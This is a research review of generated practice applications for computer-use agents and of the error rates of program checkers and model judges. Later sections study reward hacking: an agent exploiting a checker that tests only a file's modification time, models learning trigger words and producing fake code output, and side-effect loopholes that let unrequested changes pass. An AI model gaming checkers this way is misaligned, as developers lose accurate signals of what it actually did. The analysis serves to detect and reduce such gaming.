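A cloned shop has to work in every part that its fifty tasks use. *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by generating a separate small application for each task. An agent first attempts the task in a real mini-app, a small program that runs inside the messaging app WeChat. A code model uses screenshots from the attempt, even a failed one, to see what the app looks like. It then writes a web application with a local database and puts plausible wrong choices next to the right one. It also writes a reward function that reads the application's variables, and a test script that must earn the reward by carrying out the task.

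One model therefore writes the application, the checker and the test, so a single misreading of the task could affect all three. The test follows only the correct route and does not have to show that an agent fails if it does nothing. In the example Cao and colleagues use to explain their rewards, an agent that does nothing scores 0.5. The task is "order a beef burger without onions", and the agent gets half the reward if the cart contains a burger and half if it contains no onion, which is true of an empty cart. After five attempts, 17.35% of the applications had still not passed their own checks. Cao and colleagues kept the last version of each so that the training tasks would match those in the real mini-apps.

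They then tested the agents on 149 tasks in real mini-apps, with people judging the results.

| Training | Success on real mini-apps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 36.9% | 55 |
| Real mini-apps, model judge | 40.9% | 61 |
| Generated apps, model judge | 41.6% | 62 |
| Generated apps, reward function | 42.3% | 63 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that generated apps gave better results than real ones, but the difference is two tasks. The result suggests that replacing the real apps reduced performance little, if at all, and it saved a lot of time and money. The code model produced 1,118 applications for $302. An action took 0.42 seconds, compared with 4.81 in the real apps, and the researchers estimate that one pass through the training tasks would cost over $28,000 on rented phones.

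Wang and colleagues list several related collections. InfiniteWeb generates websites around the tasks they have to support, writes tests before the code, and uses programs to check its 600 tasks. WebArena-Infinity has 1,260 tasks in ten web environments, also checked by programs. Gym-Anything is meant to turn any existing software into a practice environment. It covers 7,277 tasks in 193 desktop environments, and a vision-language model checks the results against a list of criteria. Existing software has its real menus and quirks, but it doesn't always store its results where a program can read them.

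### More applications or more practice in each?

An agent trained on one imitation shop could become very good at it without learning much about other shops. To give their agents more variety, Wang and colleagues generated CUA-Gym-Hub, a set of 94 web applications that they used alongside real desktop programs. They chose the applications using data on what people use AI for and a US government database of occupations. One agent researches the product and writes a specification, another builds the application, and a third clicks every element and reports what doesn't match.

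A program can inspect, replace or reset the state of each application. The same mail application can therefore start with an empty inbox, a few threads about an approaching deadline or a large backlog, and each state allows different tasks. Every session keeps its own data, so many agents can practise in the same application without affecting one another.

To measure the effect of variety, Wang and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to imitate Claude's successful attempts.

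| Applications | Trajectories | Trajectories per application |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 80 | 3,000 | about 38 |
| 80 | 6,000 | 75 |

With the number of trajectories fixed, increasing the number of applications from 10 to 80 modestly improved the score on OSWorld-Verified. Doubling the trajectories across the 80 applications improved it much more. Wang and colleagues conclude that variety brings gains that more data alone can't. Their design can't establish this, because they didn't train a model on 6,000 trajectories from only 10 applications, and such a model might have done just as well.

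Pandya and colleagues found almost the opposite. They built twelve applications and trained a model based on Qwen3.5-9B on up to about 21,000 trajectories from them. Increasing the trajectories from 6,400 to 20,000 barely changed the WebVoyager score, from 54.8% to 55.6%, and lowered the Online-Mind2Web score from 40.1% to 37.2%. Adding applications, however, kept improving the WebVoyager score, which was highest with all twelve.

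The two results are compatible if practice in any one application brings diminishing returns. Wang's 80 applications supplied between 38 and 75 trajectories each, so each probably still had a lot left to learn from. Pandya's agent already had an average of more than 500 per application at the lower point and about 1,700 at the upper one. By the lower point, it may have already learned most of what it could from those applications about using other software. The tests also differ, since Wang and colleagues measured performance on a desktop and Pandya and colleagues on live websites.

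Chae and colleagues also report better scores as they add cloned sites, and Cao and colleagues report the same as they add generated apps. In both cases the number of tasks grows with the number of applications, so the gains could come from more varied applications, more tasks, or both.

### Shallow and deep applications

Varied applications are of little use if they are convincing only on the surface. Pandya and colleagues call an application deep if it supports every workflow its tasks require, from start to finish, and records each result in a form that a checker can test. It does not have to copy every feature of the original. A booking site can omit gift cards if no task needs them, but it is shallow if it can't set the number of guests, however many pages it has.

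The Echoverse pipeline starts with the workflows and derives specific claims about what the application must do. Agents then test these claims in the running program and repair it until at least 95% hold. The ten larger applications cover areas such as mail, banking, health records and software development. EchoStay, a lodging site, has 23 database tables and real listings from a public dataset. The other two give agents practice with controls they often fail at, date pickers in one and nested search filters in the other.

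To check a task that changes something, Echoverse compares the database before and after the attempt, then has a language model judge whether the differences match the change the task required. The model isn't given screenshots or the agent's account of what it did, so its judgment is much narrower than an ordinary model judge's. The comparison would also show any damage elsewhere in the database. However, the model is instructed to tolerate additional changes, so that an agent isn't penalised for starring an email it had to mark as read. This means that an agent that also deleted someone else's email could pass.

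Pandya and colleagues built two kinds of practice, shallow and deep, for two live sites, the recipe site Allrecipes and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The shallow practice had short, self-contained tasks, while in the deep practice early steps affected what was possible later. They trained one model on each kind and tested both models on the real sites.

| Live site | Before training | Shallow | Deep |
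|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Hugging Face | 48.0% | 48.0% | 65.0% |

They take this as evidence that training on a shallow application can be worse than no training. The decline on Allrecipes is weak support, because five points on a few dozen tasks is only about two tasks. The gain on Hugging Face is more persuasive. On that site, practice with the deep version also reduced the number of tasks where the agent ran out of steps from 15 to 9 out of 37. The two versions differed in both their applications and their tasks, so it is unclear whether the agent needed deeper software or just longer exercises.

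The date-picker and filter applications test the narrower idea that an agent learns a control by meeting it in many forms. Practice with both raised the model's score on unfamiliar types of date picker from 34.0% to 57.3%, and on unfamiliar filter panels from 62.8% to 84.8%. But practice with date pickers alone raised the filter score to 82.1%, almost as much as practice with filters did. Much of the improvement must therefore come from skills the two exercises share, such as entering exact values and checking them before submitting, rather than from knowledge of one control.

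### Repairing the application along with the tasks

A generated application can also make tasks impossible without anyone noticing. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, examined 500 generated websites with 6,842 tasks. The sites had an average of 12.4 defects each, such as broken links, placeholder text, prices that differed from page to page, and missing controls. Missing controls and workflow steps were less common than other defects but the most likely to block a task. An automatic search found a sequence of actions that completed the task for only 48.6% of the tasks.

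Zhang and colleagues use programs and language models to look for defects, then first repair those that affect the most pages and tasks or cause other defects. After the repairs, the average site had 3.3 defects and the search found a solution for 94.8% of tasks. People's success rate rose from 36.9% to 91.4%, which is important because the search might have found routes that people couldn't actually follow. Simple rule-based checks slightly raised the share of apparently feasible tasks, to 53.2%, but people's success rate fell to 27.2%.

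The repairs also affected what an agent learned. A model with fewer than 10 million parameters reached a success rate of 58.7% on generated sites it had not seen in training. When Zhang and colleagues removed the component that looks for infeasible tasks, the share of feasible tasks fell to 75.6% and the model's success rate fell to 38.5%. Removing the partial rewards for progress lowered the success rate to 42.6%, although the sites were unchanged.

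Echoverse continues these repairs after training has begun. When an attempt fails, agents investigate whether the fault lies with the model, the application, the task or the checker, and they repair any fault in the last three before using the failure as a training signal. They may not make a task less demanding just to raise the pass rate. In EchoStay, agents couldn't operate the control that sets the number of guests, so correct bookings never registered. Repairing it raised the share of affected bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%. In the chat application, the checker no longer matched the data, and correcting it raised the share of tasks it could grade from 34% to 99%.

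A model trained on the first version of EchoStay scored 16.2%, and one trained on a later version scored 38.5%. Pandya and colleagues tested each model on the tasks from its own version, so the score may have risen simply because the later test was more workable. In the main results, their untrained model scores 20.5% on EchoStay, higher than the first trained model's score on the earlier version. They argue that the effects of repairing the application, tasks and checker can't be separated, because the repaired application makes new tasks possible. Testing both trained models on the final tasks would still have shown how much better the second one was.

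### How much carries over to real software?

Generated applications leave out much of what makes real ones difficult. Wang and colleagues list login procedures, connections to other services, slow networks, rate limits and rare server failures. VeriEnv's coding agent has trouble with sites built around video or documents, and Chae and colleagues suggest substituting dummy files. Cao and colleagues found that real mini-apps sometimes take more steps because of pop-ups and loading screens. Echoverse's calendar never moves, which keeps a task the same across attempts but means the agent doesn't face the changes it would meet on a live site.

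In robotics, skills learned in simulation often fail in the physical world. Chae and colleagues expect less of this problem with generated websites, because a website is itself a program and a faithful copy of its functions should behave much like the original. Two of the studies tested the same agents on both generated and real software, which allows a rough comparison.

| System and test | Before | After | Gain in points |
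|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Genesis, generated apps | 38.9% | 49.0% | 10.1 |
| GUI-Genesis, real mini-apps | 36.9% | 42.3% | 5.4 |
| Echoverse, generated applications | 36.5% | 67.1% | 30.6 |
| Echoverse, WebVoyager | 66.5% | 71.5% | 5.0 |
| Echoverse, Online-Mind2Web | 40.5% | 43.4% | 2.9 |

In GUI-Genesis, the gain on real apps is about half the gain on generated apps. In Echoverse, the gains on live sites are at most a sixth of the gain on generated applications. The GUI-Genesis comparison is closer because its generated test apps are built from the same 149 instructions used on the real apps, although programs judged one set and people judged the other. Echoverse trains agents to change data behind a login, while its live-site tests mostly involve looking up public information, so part of the learning may not show in the test. When Pandya and colleagues added their code-hosting application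 to an earlier training set, the agent's score on the live GitHub site rose from 58.5% to 63.4%.

The small gains from Echoverse are also easier to interpret than the larger ones from AutoWebWorld. Pandya and colleagues had already taught their starting model the format for browser actions before the comparison, so its later improvement is less likely to come from learning how to issue commands.

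People judged the mini-apps, but the rest of the evidence from live sites comes from model judges. Developers can score practice dependably in a generated application, but they can't query a live site's database to check whether the practice worked. Hardly any public tests on real software exist for the workflows that most need generated applications, such as payments and medical records.

In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues combine live websites with generated ones in a pipeline called FaraGen1.5. The generated sites are used for tasks that require a login or an action that can't be undone. Three checkers score each attempt for correctness, efficiency and behaviour at critical points. The 9-billion-parameter agent trained on this mixture scored 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web and 86.6% on WebVoyager.

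The Echoverse agent, also built on Qwen3.5 and with the same number of parameters, scored 43.4% and 71.5% after training only on generated applications. Pandya and colleagues, several of whom worked on both projects, caution that the two agents aren't comparable, because the Fara agents come from a pipeline that mixes live and generated sites, while their own trained only on generated data. The gap of 15 to 20 points is still a reason to doubt that today's generated applications can replace practice on the open web, at least for public sites where an agent can practise without doing harm.

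## How often do generated checkers give the wrong verdict?

Measuring how often a generated checker is wrong requires people to review tasks or finished attempts and compare their verdicts with the checker's. The teams that built three of the pipelines described earlier have done this.

| System | What people reviewed | Correct checkers or matching verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| VeriEnv | 30 instances from cloned websites | 76% |
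| CUA-SEE | 400 attempts at generated desktop tasks | 84.0% |
| OpenComputer, before repairs to its checkers | 120 attempts at generated desktop tasks | 85.2% |
| OpenComputer, after repairs | The same 120 attempts | 94.1% |

For VeriEnv, Chae and colleagues recruited four graduate students with a background in computer science, and two of them reviewed each of 30 instances. The students judged that 90% of the tasks could be done on the cloned site as described, but that only 76% of the checkers correctly determined whether the task was complete. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure runs from about 58% to 88%, so the share of faulty checkers could be anywhere from about 12% to 42%.

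Most of these errors came from the faulty database resets described earlier, which left checkers with outdated answers. Such a checker fails correct replies but rarely passes a wrong one, because the wrong reply would have to match the outdated answer by chance. VeriEnv's agents learned only from attempts that passed, so this fault probably removed good examples from their training more often than it added bad ones. Chae and colleagues report only one figure for both kinds of error in their audit, which isn't enough to confirm this.

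The reviewers' own verdicts agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which two sides agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The audit of CUA-SEE produced a similar kappa of 0.640, but this kappa measures agreement between people and checkers rather than among people. Wang and colleagues reviewed 400 attempts by Kimi-K2.6 over four rounds of task rewriting, and their pass-or-fail verdicts matched the checkers' on 84.0%. That kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement. Agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the rounds, but each round had only about 100 attempts, so the rise could partly be luck.

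Many of the disagreements arose because the programs that export an application's state left out information the checkers needed. Other checkers were known to test only part of a task. Across 962 generated tasks, the checkers covered 92.5% of the separate requirements, and an agent that misses one of the remaining 7.5% can still pass.

OpenComputer has the best figures, partly because its team had already repaired the checkers. Wei and colleagues gave annotators 120 finished attempts, and the repaired checkers matched the human verdict on 113 of them (94%). Before the repairs, agreement was about nine points lower. In a separate run of 450 simple tasks, they traced 76 disagreements (17% of the tasks) to faulty checkers, which suggests a similar level of agreement before repairs.

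The repaired checkers agreed with people on 97.3% of individual requirements. A task has about seven checks, so if errors were independent, all seven would be right in about 83% of attempts. The checkers did better than that on whole tasks, probably because errors cluster in the same tasks and because a wrong result on one requirement doesn't change the verdict if the agent failed another.

### How model judges compare

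On the same 120 attempts, a model judge agreed with the human verdict on only 95 (79%), although it could request extra screenshots. It missed mistakes that are tiny on screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. The comparison favours programs somewhat, because Wei and colleagues had excluded tasks that a program couldn't fully check.

On live websites, developers often have no alternative to a model judge. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and Kazemnejad (2025) collected 1,302 attempts at tasks from five web benchmarks by agents built on four language models. An expert reviewed each attempt for success, side effects and needless repetition. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) later reported that none of the model judges tested had a precision above 70%, meaning that at least 30% of the attempts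 each judge accepted were failures.

Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, then built their own judge, the Universal Verifier. It writes its criteria from the task before it sees the attempt, then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. They compared it with two older judges on attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts from the benchmark WebTailBench, and outside annotators labelled 106 from Online-Mind2Web. At least two people labelled each attempt. The table shows the judges' errors in deciding whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

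| Judge and its model | WebTailBench: failures accepted | WebTailBench: successes rejected | Online-Mind2Web: failures accepted | Online-Mind2Web: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

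Giving the older judges a newer model mostly made them stricter, so they accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier accepts the fewest failures on both sets, but it rejects nearly a third of successes. Its 1% rate of accepting failures is probably optimistic, because Rosset and colleagues used the WebTailBench attempts to develop it. The 8% from outside annotators is a fairer estimate.

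These differences can greatly change an agent's published score. Fara-7B's success rate on WebVoyager was 74.6% when scored by the benchmark's own judge, but 37.9% when the Universal Verifier scored the same attempts. The true rate is probably between the two, since WebVoyager's judge is lenient and the Universal Verifier is strict. Gains of five points on WebVoyager, such as the one from training on Echoverse, are small compared with this uncertainty.

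The newest of these tests, *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), uses recordings of people instead of agents. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the instructions within a pair produces a competent recording of the wrong task. In one example, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the 115-step recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then recolouring and exporting it exactly as requested. The benchmark contains 1,373 combinations of instruction and recording, with a median length of 121 steps.

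On the harder part of the benchmark, the best judge was GPT-5.5 working through the coding tool Codex, which let it search the recording and choose which screenshots to open. It accepted 71.8% of the correct recordings and rejected 90.0% of the mismatched ones, for an average of 80.9%. On the easier part, its average was 92.6%. Lù and colleagues had sorted the combinations into the two parts by how often three other models judged them correctly, so the lower average comes from cases selected for their difficulty.

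Tools did not help every judge. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 70.4% with tools and 77.6% when it received the whole recording at once. The larger GPT-5.5 scored only 68.6% when it received the whole recording at once.

### How far people agree with one another

All these error rates treat human verdicts as correct, but people also miss things and interpret instructions differently. For AgentHorizon, annotators recorded 850 attempts that were meant to satisfy the task instructions. Reviewers did not accept 327 of them (38%) as valid examples of success because they had doubts they could not resolve.

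Rosset and colleagues found that outside annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57, about as much as they agreed with the Universal Verifier. After reading the verifier's reasoning, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute these changes to failures the annotators had overlooked. Some annotators may also have deferred to a confident explanation, which would make the verifier seem more accurate than it is.

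Standards also differ between teams. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful and judged 8 of them failures under their own guidelines. Under those guidelines, an attempt succeeds if a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent may round $5.95 to $6, for example, but may not buy a warranty that the user never requested.

Some of the remaining gap between checkers and people therefore comes from disagreement about what the task required. The human reviewers for AgentRewardBench agreed with one another on 89.3% of verdicts. OpenComputer's 94.1% is higher, but this doesn't show that its checkers are more reliable than people, because the contents of a file are usually easier to judge than success on a live website.

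### Hand-written checkers make mistakes too

Dong and colleagues found an error rate of 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%) in 150 failure verdicts from hand-written checkers. In 10.7% of cases, the agent had succeeded but the checker rejected its work. In another 4.7%, the task was broken, for example because a CAPTCHA blocked the agent. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model first reviewed every attempt. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of them, including every one on which the models disagreed. The other 46 labels are based only on the models' agreement, so they could include mistakes that both models made.

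The error rate depended on what the checkers inspected. On WebArena, whose checkers often compare text, 5 of 23 failure verdicts were wrong. On OSWorld, 10 of 57 were wrong, mostly because the checkers didn't recognise an alternative solution. On WorkArena, a set of browser tasks in the business software ServiceNow, the reviewers found no wrong verdicts among 24. WorkArena's checkers compare fields in a stored record, which leaves less room for differences in wording.

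Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, looked for false acceptances by adding one unrequested change to a correct run and submitting the altered run to the benchmark's own checker. A separate look at the stored data confirmed that the change had taken effect.

WorkArena's form checker passed all 36 usable runs in which Abrich filled in an extra field. A script on the page is meant to catch this by setting a flag when someone changes a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the checker reads it. In a second experiment, the checker ran after every field entry and caught 16 of 24 such changes. It missed the eight in which the extra entry was a text or reference field filled in just before submission.

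AppWorld is a collection of simulated everyday apps that agents control through program calls instead of a screen, so it is only indirect evidence about interface agents. One task asks the agent to request payment from coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. The correct run sends three requests, but the tests also pass a run that sends one of them twice, because they match each request to a coworker without counting the requests. Abrich repeated the final write in 48 tasks. The repeat changed data in 15 of them, and AppWorld's tests passed 6 of those.

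Both checkers handled ordinary failures well. Abrich introduced omissions and wrong values into 261 runs, and the checkers rejected 252. They correctly passed the other nine because the omitted field already contained the requested value by default.

These results show that the loopholes exist, but not how often agents use them. Abrich designed the changes after reading the checkers' code, and 48 of the 84 planned WorkArena comparisons produced no usable result. He also has a commercial interest in the problem, because he runs a company that makes software for checking the effects of automated actions. There is some evidence that agents make such mistakes unprompted. Of AppWorld's published baseline runs, 249 created a payment request, and 29 of those repeated an identical call. All 29 failed their tests, so none passed wrongly.

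Model judges have trouble with side effects too. AgentHorizon contains 232 recordings in which someone achieved the goal but also did something harmful or unwanted. Abrich reports that GPT-5.5 in Codex, the best judge in this category, identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of them. It may have rejected other recordings for a different reason.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared generated and official checkers outside interface work in *Veritas*, using customer-service dialogues, code repair and command-line tasks. They first tested the official checkers on reference solutions, empty attempts and deliberately damaged work, and removed cases where the official verdict was clearly wrong. Official checkers more often erred by accepting wrong work, while generated ones mostly erred by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the Veritas checkers accepted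 only 45% of the reference solutions.

Interface pipelines may produce fewer overly strict checkers than Veritas. The model that writes a Veritas checker never sees a finished solution, whereas CUA-Gym and UI-Mate discard any checker that rejects the reference state, which removes many overly strict ones. Some Veritas checkers judged too strict may also be correct. If an official checker is too lenient and the screening missed it, a stricter and more accurate generated checker counts as wrong.

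### Six causes of wrong verdicts

The same error rate can come from very different faults.

| Cause | Usual error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The test is too loose | False acceptance | In a customer-service task without a screen, a generated checker passed a run because the dialogue contained a date of birth, although the database recorded no identity check (Zhang and colleagues) |
| The test is too strict | False rejection | WebArena failed an agent that had correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top ten book posts (Dong and colleagues) |
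| The checker can't see the relevant state | Either | CUA-SEE's export programs left out part of an application's state (Wang and colleagues) |
| A reset changes the data | Mostly false rejection | VeriEnv refilled a site's database, but the checker kept the old answer (Chae and colleagues) |
| The instruction is ambiguous | Either | A user asks where the NeurIPS 2025 conference is taking place, and the agent leaves out the secondary venue in Mexico City (Rosset and colleagues) |
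| The checker ignores side effects | False acceptance | AppWorld passed a run that sent a coworker the same payment request twice (Abrich) |

The causes can overlap. WorkArena's form checker misses a side effect because the flag that would reveal that effect has disappeared. An ambiguous instruction may also lead to an overly strict test if the checker's author considered only one reading.

These audits don't show which cause is most common, because each was suited to finding particular causes. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they couldn't detect lenient tests. Abrich looked for side effects and found them. The VeriEnv reviewers examined a system with faulty resets, and correcting that one fault could raise its accuracy considerably.

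A failure caused by a CAPTCHA or a login wall is harder to classify. The checker is right that the user didn't get what they wanted, but its verdict is weak evidence of the agent's skill. Rosset and colleagues therefore give each attempt two scores, one for the outcome and one for how well the agent carried out the steps within its control.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones. Its accuracy is 90% however often the agent succeeds. But developers who train an agent on accepted attempts need to know how many of those attempts are real successes. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the checker accepts a share a of successes and a share b of failures, the answer is

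p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

If an agent succeeds in 200 of 1,000 attempts, a checker that accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures will accept 180 successes and 80 failures, so 69% of the accepted attempts are real successes. If the agent succeeds in only 50 of the 1,000 attempts, the same checker will accept 45 successes and 95 failures, so only 32% of the accepted attempts are real successes. With this weaker agent, a checker that rejected everything would be 95% accurate, while the useful checker would be 90% accurate.

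The table applies the formula to published error rates. This is accurate only if each judge's error rate stays the same with a stronger or weaker agent, which it may not.

| Judge and test | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Real successes among accepted attempts, agent at 20% | The same, agent at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, Online-Mind2Web | 69% | 8% | 68% | 31% |
| WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o, Online-Mind2Web | 88% | 60% | 27% | 7% |
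| Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools, AgentHorizon (harder part) | 65.6% | 10.3% | 61% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B without tools, AgentHorizon (harder part) | 93.8% | 38.5% | 38% | 11% |

Gemini and Qwen have almost the same average accuracy on AgentHorizon, 77.7% and 77.6%. But when an agent succeeds 20% of the time, most of the attempts Gemini accepts are real successes, while most of those Qwen accepts are failures. Qwen would be the better choice for someone who wants to lose as few good attempts as possible and can remove the bad ones later.

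The share of failure verdicts that are wrong is misleading in a similar way, because the share of successes that a checker rejects also depends on how often the agent passes. Dong and colleagues found that 10.7% of recorded failures were really successes. If an agent passes 50 of 100 attempts and every pass is correct, about 5 of the 50 failures are successes that the checker missed, so it rejected about 5 of 55 successes, or roughly 10%. If the agent passes only 10 attempts, the same rate means that nearly 10 of the 90 failures are successes, so the checker rejected about half of all successes.

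An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors are spread over many tasks or concentrated in a few. A false-acceptance rate of 10% could mean that a checker passes one failed attempt in ten on every task, or every failed attempt on one task in ten. When the checker is a program, errors tend to be concentrated, because the same flaw affects every attempt at a task. Abrich grouped runs that made the same kind of change to variants of the same task, and in 107 of 109 groups every run got the same verdict.

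## What does an agent learn from a checker that is wrong?

A checker program usually makes the same mistake whenever an agent produces the same kind of result. If the agent receives a reward because of that mistake during training, it can learn to repeat the behavior that earned it. Errors that fall at random on good and bad attempts do much less harm. Most of the evidence for this difference comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers can work out the right verdict for every answer, and far less comes from agents that operate software.

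### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a checker accepts a share a of successful attempts and a share b of failed ones. An agent that succeeds with probability p then earns an average reward of

p·a + (1 − p)·b = b + (a − b)p

Suppose a checker accepts a fraction a of successes and a fraction b of failures. If a is 90% and b is 10%, an agent that succeeds in 20% of its attempts gets an average reward of 0.26. Improving to 50% raises the reward to 0.50, a gain of 0.24, compared with 0.30 under a perfect checker. When training compares attempts at the same task, subtracting the group's mean removes the constant b and leaves the difference a − b. As long as a is larger than b, successes receive more reward on average than failures, so the agent learns in the right direction, but more slowly than with a perfect checker. On Online-Mind2Web, the error rates of WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o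 leave 28% of the reward difference that a perfect checker would give, and those of the Universal Verifier leave 61%.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this idea into a model of training. They treat each typical way of answering a question as one arm of a slot machine, a set-up known as a multi-armed bandit, and calculate how Group Relative Policy Optimization moves probability between the arms. In the simplest case, the probability q of a wrong answer changes at the rate

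dq/dt = −η · (a − b)/σ · q²(1 − q)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly a − b, so its sign determines the direction. If a is larger than b, wrong answers die out. If the two are equal, the agent drifts, and if b is larger, wrong answers take over.

To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs for 10,239 problems and reversed some of the verdicts at random. They ran each combination of error rates five times. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

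| Correct programs accepted (a) | Wrong programs accepted (b) | a − b | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction changes at the point the model predicts. Rad and colleagues also expect noisy training to reach the same final score as clean training if it runs long enough, but their noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps. The two rows with a difference of 0.3 suggest that false acceptances harm training somewhat more than false rejections. One reason may be the division by the standard deviation, which gives each pass more weight when few attempts pass.

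*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and found the same general pattern, with exceptions. In one mathematics experiment, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a test even though the verdicts on 40% of the training questions were reversed. With correct verdicts it reached 75.9%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. At that rate a − b is still 0.4, and the bandit model predicts nothing worse than slower learning. Tolerance for wrong verdicts therefore varies between language models, and 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

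Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that random reversals imitate real checkers poorly, since real checkers usually apply fixed rules. The objection also applies to state checkers for interface tasks, because an agent that repeats a wrongly accepted attempt can expect to pass again.

### Errors that the agent can trigger

The formula treats b as fixed, but b is an average over all the ways an agent can fail. Training changes how common each kind of failure is.

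One bad checker for the euro task tests only the file's modification time. Suppose the agent has two strategies. It can format the column and save the file, which works in 60% of attempts, and in the other 40% it runs out of steps before saving. Or it can open the workbook and save it immediately, which never does the task but always passes. The table shows what happens as the agent uses the shortcut more often.

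| Attempts that use the shortcut | Average reward | True success rate | Failures accepted (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.61 | 59% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 30% | 71% |
| 90% | 0.96 | 6% | 96% |

At the start, this checker accepts every success and only one failure in twenty. It still accepts every success in the last row, so a is larger than b throughout, but by then the agent has almost stopped doing the task.

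Training favors the shortcut because it scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. Suppose an agent makes seven honest attempts, of which four succeed, and takes the shortcut once. The shortcut and four honest attempts pass, so each pass has an advantage of +0.77 and each fail −1.29. The shortcut therefore gets +0.77, while the honest attempts average −0.11. Practice could also make the honest strategy more reliable, but at best it would score as well as the shortcut.

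Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced such failures deliberately, using sums of decimal numbers. They added one fault at a time to a correct checker and kept the correct verdicts for comparison. Training with the correct checker reached a score of 85.6%. In one experiment, the faulty checker also passed any answer containing a certain word. When the word was a polite opening, the model learned to use it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its score levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was the name of a programming language, the model began to write imitation code with made-up results, and its score fell to 0.6%.

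The two words paid equally well. They differed in the behaviour that came with them, which Egashira and colleagues measure as a "conditional advantage":

C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain t

Here t is the trigger, and the advantage comes from the correct verdicts. When answers with the trigger are already common, rewarding them causes a collapse if they tend to be worse than other answers. If they tend to be better, the score rises and then levels off. A trigger that is rare and comes with worse answers tends to disappear before it does damage.

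Another of their experiments shows that a checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to how well training with it will work. One faulty checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side. A second accepted only those on one side, so it made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it gave worse results. The one-sided error probably taught the model to estimate consistently too high or too low.

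### Weak tests that agents did not exploit

A checker can accept the same wrong answers every time without training an agent to produce them. The clearest evidence comes from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Each exercise has about three tests, which some wrong programs pass. An extended version has about 105 per exercise. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a small coding model on the same 250 exercises, rewarding some copies with the original tests and others with the extended set. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance and repeated each run with five random seeds.

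The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. However, on new exercises scored with the extra tests, the models trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower than the other models, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. The extra tests also make mistakes. Zhang audited the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that only about 48% were actually wrong.

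These false acceptances did not become more common over 400 training steps. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, which looked like honest attempts. Training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for weaknesses in the tests. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and found the same main patterns, but limits his conclusions to models of this size and runs of this length.

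The results are compatible with those of Egashira and colleagues if it matters how many tasks an error affects. A wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise doesn't help with the next, and a correct program would earn the same reward. In the arithmetic experiments, one word earned a reward on every problem. By this reasoning, a fault in a single interface task's checker is less dangerous than one that thousands of tasks share. OpenComputer's tasks share their inspection commands, and systems such as PAE use one model judge for every task, so a single habit could earn rewards on many tasks.

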